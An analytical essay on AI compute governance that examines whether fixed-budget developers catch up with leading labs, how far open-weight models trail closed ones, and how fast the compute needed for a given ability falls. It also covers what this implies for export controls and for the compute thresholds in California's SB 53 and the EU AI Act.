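In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compare a leading developer, which spends more on training every year, with one that trains "meek" models on a small, fixed yearly budget. By their figures, better algorithms and data multiply what a FLOP can do by 2.8 each year (*g_a*), and better hardware multiplies the number of FLOPs a dollar buys by 1.4 (*g_h*). Both developers get these gains, but only the leader also increases its spending, by a factor of 3.57 each year (*g_i*).

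The paper's measure of performance is loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Loss follows a scaling law, *L* = *A* × *C*^(−α) + *L_0*, where *C* is effective compute and *L_0* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. If both developers start with *C_0*, the gap between them after *t* years is:

gap = *A* × [(*g_a* *g_h*)^*t* × *C_0*]^(−α) − *A* × [(*g_a* *g_h* *g_i*)^*t* × *C_0*]^(−α)

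The first term is the fixed-budget developer's distance from the floor, and the second is the leader's. The gap widens at first but must eventually close, because both terms shrink towards zero. The table shows this with the paper's values (*A* = 1070, α = 0.155) and a starting budget of $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP.

| Years | Leader's spending | Fixed budget: loss above floor | Leader: loss above floor | Gap |
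|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years. By year ten the leader spends 340,000 times as much as its rival but has less than half its peak advantage. Spending in year 20 would equal roughly the whole world's annual output, so the leader has to slow its spending well before then. Gundlach and colleagues find that a slowdown changes little, because by then the leader gains so little from extra compute. The date of the peak is less certain, since an older estimate of α, 0.057, moves it to about ten years.

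Two models with nearly the same loss could still differ greatly in ability. Very little ordinary text involves arithmetic, for instance, so a model that has learned to add scores only slightly better than one that hasn't. The argument also assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now train their best models partly on text that models generate and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and can teach skills that the human text doesn't contain. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds for these methods. This is a serious weakness in the argument, since much of the recent progress comes from such training.

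### Which measures converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), co-written by all three researchers from the earlier paper, examines measures other than loss. It considers any measure *P*(*C*) that changes smoothly with effective compute *C* and never falls as compute rises. Suppose two developers start with compute *C_0*, and the leader's compute grows by a factor *b* each year while the fixed-budget developer's grows by a smaller factor *a*. The paper calls the measure "meek" if the difference *P*(*b*^*t* × *C_0*) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C_0*) always shrinks to zero in the end, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

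They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, since both developers' scores approach that limit. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, so that *P*(*C*) / log log *C* tends to zero. The proof assumes that the measure's growth eventually settles into a regular pattern. Very few measures grow more slowly than log log *C*, which rises by only 0.7 between 10^20 and 10^40 FLOP.

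The boundary falls there because the logarithms of the two developers' compute approach a constant ratio. The leader's is *t* log *b* + log *C_0* and the other developer's is *t* log *a* + log *C_0*, so the ratio approaches log *b* / log *a* over time. Taking the logarithm again turns a constant ratio into a constant difference, so on a measure equal to log log *C* the leader's advantage settles at a fixed amount and never disappears. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the same measures are meek if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence takes longer.

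The same ability can have an upper limit on one measure and none on another. A score out of 100 on a fixed test is capped, but the number of nines in a model's reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%) can keep rising, in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. The leader's advantage in nines therefore keeps growing even when both models score above 99% and their scores are almost equal. That growth is slow, however. At the rates in the earlier paper, the leader would gain one extra nine on its rival about every twelve years.

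### How long the delay lasts

The growth rates also imply a waiting time. The calculation here is an illustration with round numbers and does not come from either paper. Take *g_a* = 3, *g_h* = 1.4 and *g_i* = 4. The leader's effective compute then grows 16.8-fold a year and the fixed-budget developer's grows 4.2-fold. If the leader first has some ability in year *T*, the other developer reaches it in the year *t* when its compute has grown by as much:

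4.2^*t* = 16.8^*T*, so *t* = *T* × ln 16.8 / ln 4.2 ≈ 2*T*

The follower gains an ability one year after the leader if the leader reaches it in year one, and nearly five years after if the leader reaches it in year five. Fogelson and colleagues use slightly different rates, which give about 1.8*T*. The lag in years grows even while the gap in loss shrinks, because the leader's later improvements take longer to match but each adds less on a measure with a ceiling.

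Chip controls could limit the fixed-budget developer to gains from better methods, while secrecy could limit it to gains from better hardware. The table assumes that the leader continues to get both.

| What reaches the fixed-budget developer | Its yearly growth | Arrival | Lag for an ability the leader has in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods and better chips | 4.2-fold | 2.0*T* | 4.8 years |
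| Better methods only | 3-fold | 2.6*T* | 7.8 years |
| Better chips only | 1.4-fold | 8.4*T* | 37 years |

On these numbers, a developer with little compute benefits much more from published methods than from improving chips. Freezing its hardware adds three years to the lag, while cutting it off from every new method adds over thirty. This suggests that hardware controls alone are a weak substitute for keeping methods private, although total secrecy is unrealistic and would not affect methods that are already public. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leading companies may keep some methods secret, which would slow the others considerably. They point out that the others still catch up eventually on bounded measures, provided that some progress is still shared.

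Controls can also take away chips that a developer already has. Losing nine-tenths of its compute sets the fixed-budget developer back by ln 10 / ln 4.2, or 1.6 years, and losing 99% sets it back by 3.2 years. The setback depends on how fast methods improve, but not on what the leader does. At Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold improvement a year, the tenfold cut would set the developer back by only about 15 months.

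All of this assumes the leader keeps quadrupling its spending. If it stopped in year five, the lag would stay at 4.8 years instead of lengthening. Fogelson and colleagues expect companies to go on scaling only while their revenue grows fast enough to pay for it.

### A fixed level of danger or a lead over defenders

Whether a delay is enough depends on what makes a model dangerous. Some harms need only a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues give examples such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, reproducing a known software flaw and automating a phishing campaign. They conclude that for such abilities, compute controls act as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling".

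Other harms depend on whether an attacker is ahead of others in how many targets it can hit, how fast it can hit them, and how well its system adapts when defenders respond. For these harms, an advantage in compute can last, and controls that keep an attacker short of chips can protect people for as long as the controls remain effective.

Chess shows the difference between beating a fixed opponent and beating one that also improves. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so better engines no longer matter for beating people. But their measure of playing strength has no upper limit. Leaving draws aside, a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the two players' combined strength. If the champion has a strength of 1 and two engines have strengths of 99 and 9,999 (invented numbers), the engines beat the champion 99% and 99.99%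 of the time, which is nearly the same, but the stronger engine wins 99% of the games between them. A dangerous biological protocol is like the game against the champion, because biology doesn't get better at resisting. Attacking a network whose defenders also have strong models is more like the game between engines.

The length of task that a model can complete shows the same split in a practical skill. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Fogelson and colleagues extend METR's earlier trend, in which this length doubled every seven months, and let a fixed-budget developer follow it more slowly from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Their formula gives these figures:

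| Years after GPT-4 | Task length at 50% success, leader | Task length at 50% success, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

By year ten, the leader's advantage has almost gone if the dangerous job takes an expert an hour, but it has grown enormously if the danger comes from being able to run longer operations than anyone else. Fogelson and colleagues call their estimates stylised and do not offer them as forecasts. Progress has since been faster than the trend they used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, which would bring the dates forward without changing the pattern.

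Jobs with many steps fall in between. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step job only 12% of the time. At 99% a step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. Smaller developers still catch up because success can't exceed 100%, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer the more steps a job has. Governments would therefore get a longer delay with a complicated weapon than with a simple one.

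Real cases can mix the two kinds of danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The model has crossed a fixed threshold, but each attack works only until people update their browsers, so the damage depends on how quickly defenders respond.

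Fogelson and colleagues say that their framework cannot handle contests in which only rank counts, such as a contract that goes to the best model, because the leader could win every time with a lead too small to measure. The framework also cannot determine whether wider access helps attackers or defenders, because finding flaws and repairing them are different skills that may improve at different rates. They also warn that expected harm can rise while the failure rate falls. If a model misbehaves in a share ε of cases and the harm from each failure grows *r*-fold a year, expected harm after *t* years is ε × *r*^*t*.

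### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody has good measurements of developers with fixed budgets. Gundlach and colleagues used the number of weights in a model as a stand-in for training compute but found the results inconclusive, with the gap in test scores constant or widening. Researchers have much better data on open-weight models, and their lag matters more in practice because releasing a model gives its abilities to people who could never have trained it.

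Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. The average had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This method counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores could plausibly be noise. If the open-weight model must score higher than the closed one, the average lag is six months. The gap in scores supports the longer estimate. It averaged eight points, and Epoch AI reports that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about seven months of progress.

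*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, which are based on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

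These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models.

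Among dangerous AI skills, hacking has the best data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. The lag was longer in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network than on short tasks. This is consistent with errors compounding over many steps, although AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, placed the newer GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

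A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability at release. The two results may be compatible, because AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from two closed models, and a rival three months behind a sudden jump can look very weak.

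The choice of measure also affects comparisons between countries. According to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted in Business Today (2026), the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to an American model from the previous December. A lead of a few per cent and a lag of half a year may describe the same gap, but the lag is more useful to a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare.

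The measured lags don't steadily lengthen, although the fixed-budget calculation implies that they should. The most likely reason is that open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets and can also learn from the leaders' models. DeepSeek comes closer than most to a constant budget. Epoch AI estimates that the company used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3 in December 2024 and 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2 a year later. V3.2 used only a quarter more compute but scored 13 points higher, about as much as the leaders gain in a year. V3.2 is a reasoning model and the original V3 was not, so this single change in method may explain much of the rise.

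Gundlach and colleagues call the leader's period of advantage a "governance window", much like the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe. They add that it also lets small groups accumulate power. Open-weight releases shorten that window. In the earlier example, a fixed-budget developer needs almost three more years to train an ability that the leader reached in year three. The developer could instead download a model with that ability within four to seven months of the leader's release, if the lags AISI measured for hacking apply. Compute controls can delay the spread of an ability by years only if every developer with enough chips keeps its weights private.

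## How fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling

The delays calculated so far assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold or sixfold each year. Other estimates range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold. At the lowest rate, someone with a single chip would have to wait more than three decades to train a model that now requires a large data centre. At the highest rate, the wait would be about two years. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

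### How researchers measure the fall

Researchers compare two methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines as a ratio of FLOP:

gain = FLOP needed with the old method / FLOP needed with the new method

Both methods have to reach the same result. A gain of 2 means that the new one needs half as much compute.

The direct way to measure the gain is to train models with each method. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes such a test on a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million weights instead of 1.5 billion. The same test would be far too expensive at the scale of the strongest models, because training with outdated methods would take perhaps 10^26 FLOP or more.

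Most estimates therefore come from comparing existing models to see how much less compute the later ones used to reach the same score. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *C_0* FLOP today will take *C_0* / *g*^*t* after *t* years. The compute needed halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months, or 7.6 months if *g* is 3.

The rate of decline depends on which improvements are counted. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts both the transformer and the first reasoning models as software progress. An estimate based only on pre-training includes the transformer but misses most of the gains from reasoning models.

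*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes catch-up progress, which lowers the compute needed for an ability that some model already has, from frontier progress, which improves the best models at a given amount of compute. Developers who are catching up have some advantages because they know the ability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The rate of catch-up progress is more relevant to the spread of a dangerous ability, but part of that progress is possible only because someone with more compute developed the ability first.

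### Why the estimates run from threefold to sixtyfold

The threefold-a-year figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which Scher calls the canonical study. The paper covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pre-training.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reached a similar figure, 3.5-fold, in a different way. It used several sizes of model from two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, the length of task a model could complete rose in about the same regular pattern as training compute increased, even though the developers used different methods. The paper combined that relationship with a model of how research turns compute into progress to estimate the contribution of better methods.

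The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Epoch AI first had to solve a problem with the tests. The strongest models get nearly full marks on old tests, and old models score almost nothing on new ones, so no single test covers the whole period. Epoch AI put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by fitting this formula to 1,324 scores:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

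Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both tests.

Epoch AI says its efficiency estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A single estimate won't be accurate for every skill, though. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could likewise fall faster or slower than the average.

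Scher looked only at how quickly later models matched the abilities of earlier ones with less compute, and found much faster progress, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Scher used models released from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each level on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher picked out every model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute at that level. The median across levels was 16-fold. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold.

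The rate of decline varies widely across the twelve ability levels. The compute needed fell between 10-fold and 26-fold for half of them, but about twofold for one and about 30,000-fold for another. The 30,000-fold figure came from six models released within seven months of each other.

A reader objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. People in the field widely believe that both models' developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, almost any later model with the same score would look like a huge advance. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader withdrew the claim about the two models but still thought that results so sensitive to small choices could not establish a rate.

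Other problems are harder to check. Developers may tune newer models more closely to the tests. More of the newer models are reasoning models, which shift some compute from training to use, so the fall in training compute overstates the saving in total compute. Scher also had to leave out closed models whose compute outsiders could not estimate well, which could bias the result in either direction.

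Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold. The critical reader's forecast was similar. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp had taken an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the reader expected someone to match it within a year using about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. Both agreed that threefold is too slow for catching up. I think a 16-fold fall is plausible over a year or two, and I put much less weight on 60-fold, which depends heavily on a few steep trend lines.

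### Gains that appear only in large runs

Many methods are scale-dependent, meaning they help a large training run much more than a small one, so a single yearly rate doesn't describe the savings at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

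Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the MIT group behind the argument about meek models, suggest that most past progress was of this kind. Extrapolating to runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, they attribute 91% of the total gain to two changes. The first was the switch to the transformer from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The second, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Most of the other innovations they tested helped runs of every size about equally, but together gave less than a tenfold gain.

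*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post that draws on those experiments, explains how scale-dependence can inflate the historical estimates. Suppose that transformers are *N* times as efficient as LSTMs in runs of the size common in 2018, and 10*N* times as efficient at the size common in 2025. If developers had switched once and then only trained larger models, a historical fit would still record an extra tenfold gain over those seven years, although nobody had improved a method. The post estimates that core algorithms, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This figure leaves out better data, which the author considers important, and the author claims no expertise in training LLMs.

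A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three families of models trained without distillation. Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth as much compute as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference. This suggests that developers can have a tenfold advantage in efficiency that a reader of their papers would not know how to copy. The comparison is poor evidence about progress over time, because the most efficient family is the oldest.

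Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress directly in small runs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public collection of text, starting with GPT-2's recipe and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, or about seven hours on one H100. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, because the differences in training text ruled out a fair comparison of losses.

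Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. A threefold annual reduction would have come to 729-fold over the same six years.

Nanochat, the cheap reproduction of GPT-2 described earlier, fits this slower rate. The cost of training GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly attributes sixfold of this to cheaper hardware, fivefold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to better use of the chips and eightfold to better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, together by 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

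Patel and Han warn that their split may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. That benefit can't be detected in an experiment that never exceeds 10^19 FLOP, and someone with few chips would gain little from it.

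Davidson thinks scale-dependence distorts companies' own measurements much less. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3. If it instead used the new methods to train a model at the old scale of 10^25, and the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain would be 2.5. The correction is modest because the company's runs grew only threefold. Someone trying to reproduce a leading model on a small cluster may be working at a thousandth of the scale, where much more of the gain could disappear.

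| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2018–2026 | Core algorithms, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla | 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Public recipes and data in very small runs | 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 3-fold |
| Epoch AI | Up to 2025 | Compute needed for a score based on many tests | 6-fold |
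| Scher | 2023–2025 | Catching up, including later training and distillation | 16- to 60-fold |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in late 2026

Outsiders have had to guess how much compute the leading companies' models take, but Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. In March 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model and expected future models to be much bigger. Yet most of the 2026 models still took less than 10^26 FLOP, although they were far more capable.

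The statement doesn't give a yearly rate, because Anthropic did not say how much compute each model took. It also allows for exceptions. In the discussion of backslashN's post, Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the largest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods introduced later in 2026 were about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a model as good as Fable 5.0 would now take about 10^26 FLOP.

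OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that companies should track how well their models predict text before any later training, and gives OpenAI's own record. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pre-training loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8.

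*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models released since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This does not mean that the compute needed for a given ability is falling seven times as fast. A company can lower its loss by training with more compute, using better methods or both, and the loss figures alone aren't enough to tell which. The slow period may also be a poor baseline. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all its progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

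Forum user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the sudden drop came from OpenAI applying two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the company had struggled to train larger models for those two years and solved the problem around March 2026. If so, the steep line mostly shows OpenAI catching up with its own earlier ideas, and it should flatten. The small amount of text in OpenAI's test set is another reason for caution. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no similar break in two indices of what models can do. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

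Pre-training loss can also fail to reflect large improvements from later training. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in open-weight reasoning models and found that capability among models with equal pre-training loss still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Estimates of falling compute needs that cover only pre-training may therefore miss a large part of recent progress.

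### From 10^26 FLOP to a single chip

If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the compute needed has to fall about 7,900-fold before one H100 could train a model with that ability in a year. That would take ln 7,900 / ln *g* years. The last column shows how soon the same ability would need less than 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly fall | Need halves every | Years until it takes one GPU-year | Years until it takes 10^25 FLOP |
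|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 13 months | 14 | 3.6 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The tenfold fall in the last column is well within what researchers have observed, but the 7,900-fold fall is a much bolder extrapolation. Each of Scher's lines covers less than two and a half years, and the high rates come from a period when developers were adopting reasoning and learning to copy stronger models. The initial adoption of reasoning can't be repeated. Copying may continue to help, but only while there is a stronger model to copy.

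The lower rows are even more doubtful because some efficiency gains depend on the scale of the training run. To train the model on one chip, a developer needs methods that work well at 10^22 FLOP. A technique that saves compute only in runs of 10^26 FLOP doesn't help, even though it would raise a leading company's measured efficiency. Patel and Han's small-run results are closer to this developer's situation, and at their rate the wait is 14 years.

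Some sources of progress also have limits. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that chips cannot run at more than 100% of their peak speed and that developers cannot store a weight in less than one bit. Savings from these sources affect the chips and time needed more than the number of operations, but both matter to someone with a single GPU. Patel and Han similarly note that filtering can improve a fixed collection of text only so much, but they don't know how far text written by AI models can extend the supply.

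Progress could also speed up. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the sort an automated researcher could find by trial and error. Automating that search would make the compute needed fall sooner, but it would not remove the limits on what a small training run can learn. I think that a 10-fold to 100-fold fall is likely over the next few years, and that nobody has good evidence about whether one chip will ever be enough for an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP. The 10-fold to 100-fold fall matters more for compute controls than a fall to one chip, because clusters of 100 chips are already hard to find.

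### What happens to legal thresholds

Laws that regulate AI models by training compute set fixed thresholds. California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American executive order of October 2023, which also used a compute threshold.

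As methods improve, more capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. An ability that would have required 10^26 FLOP when the executive order appeared would need about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later at the threefold annual rate, or 4.6 × 10^23 at the sixfold rate. A developer could train a model with that ability today without reaching either the Californian or the European threshold.

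Anthropic disclosed that some of the most capable models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This weakens one possible defense of thresholds, that the laws are meant to cover whichever models are most capable at the time and that those models should keep getting larger. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

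Lowering a compute threshold tenfold makes up for only one to two years of progress if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold or sixfold a year. Each cut also covers more models that are harmless or already common. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 would cover every new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek's V3.

Both laws also count training done after pre-training, but the number of operations is a poor guide to how much ability that training adds. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning (invented figures). The total is 9.5 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, even if the reinforcement learning made as much difference as it did between GPT-4o and o3. Neither law counts the compute used to run the finished model, although a reasoning model relies heavily on it.

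A limit on pre-training alone would be even easier to get around. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries such a limit would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Legislators can reduce these problems by not relying on compute alone. The AI Act allows the European Commission to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities, and to change the threshold as technology improves. McCandlish wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. But regulators also need to know how much compute a model took, which companies usually keep secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimated the compute used for Claude, so a regulator who relied on their estimates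 could have placed some models on the wrong side of the 10^26 threshold.

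## Whether better methods can be found and used without large compute

Better methods can reduce the compute needed for an AI ability, but this helps people with few chips only if they know the methods. Leading developers now keep many of their methods secret, so everyone else has to wait for those methods to get out or find their own. Finding methods also takes compute, because researchers have to train models to learn which ideas work.

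### What leading developers keep secret

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed performance data for unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might stop the acceleration.

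Anthropic was just as guarded about Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026 that was much more capable than its predecessors. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers and called the details "research-sensitive", as quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic has commercial reasons for secrecy, and the METR redactions may cover measurements as well as methods, but the company evidently expects competitors to benefit from what it withholds.

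Companies developed most of the methods that other developers rely on. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett's 2025 paper, catalogues 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Companies developed 29 of them and academics seven. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 that Barnett lists for V3. If large companies stop publishing, developers like DeepSeek will lose their main source of new methods, though they can still use everything already published.

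How much secrecy slows other developers depends on how long it lasts. If the leading developers' methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, the total reduction reaches 100-fold in 4.2 years. If each method becomes public two years after its discovery, other developers reach the same reduction after 6.2 years and stay two years behind. If half of each year's gain (on a logarithmic scale) stays secret permanently, the compute other developers need falls only 1.7-fold a year. They then take 8.4 years to reach a 100-fold reduction, and the gap keeps growing.

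Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, which suggests that either few methods stay secret for long or developers do without them by training on a stronger model's outputs. Secrecy is also fragile, because a leaked method is as hard to withdraw as a published one.

### How much compute past discoveries took

Barnett estimated the compute behind each innovation in the catalogue by adding up the training runs in the original paper. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations. Counting the entries shows how many discoveries would have fitted within different limits:

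| Limit on total operations | Time on one H100 | Innovations within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 3 days | 14 of 36 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1 month | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 months | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 years | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 years | 36 of 36 |

The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day. Barnett finds that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations studied. Barnett also doubts that American export controls slow the discovery of methods in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for that research.

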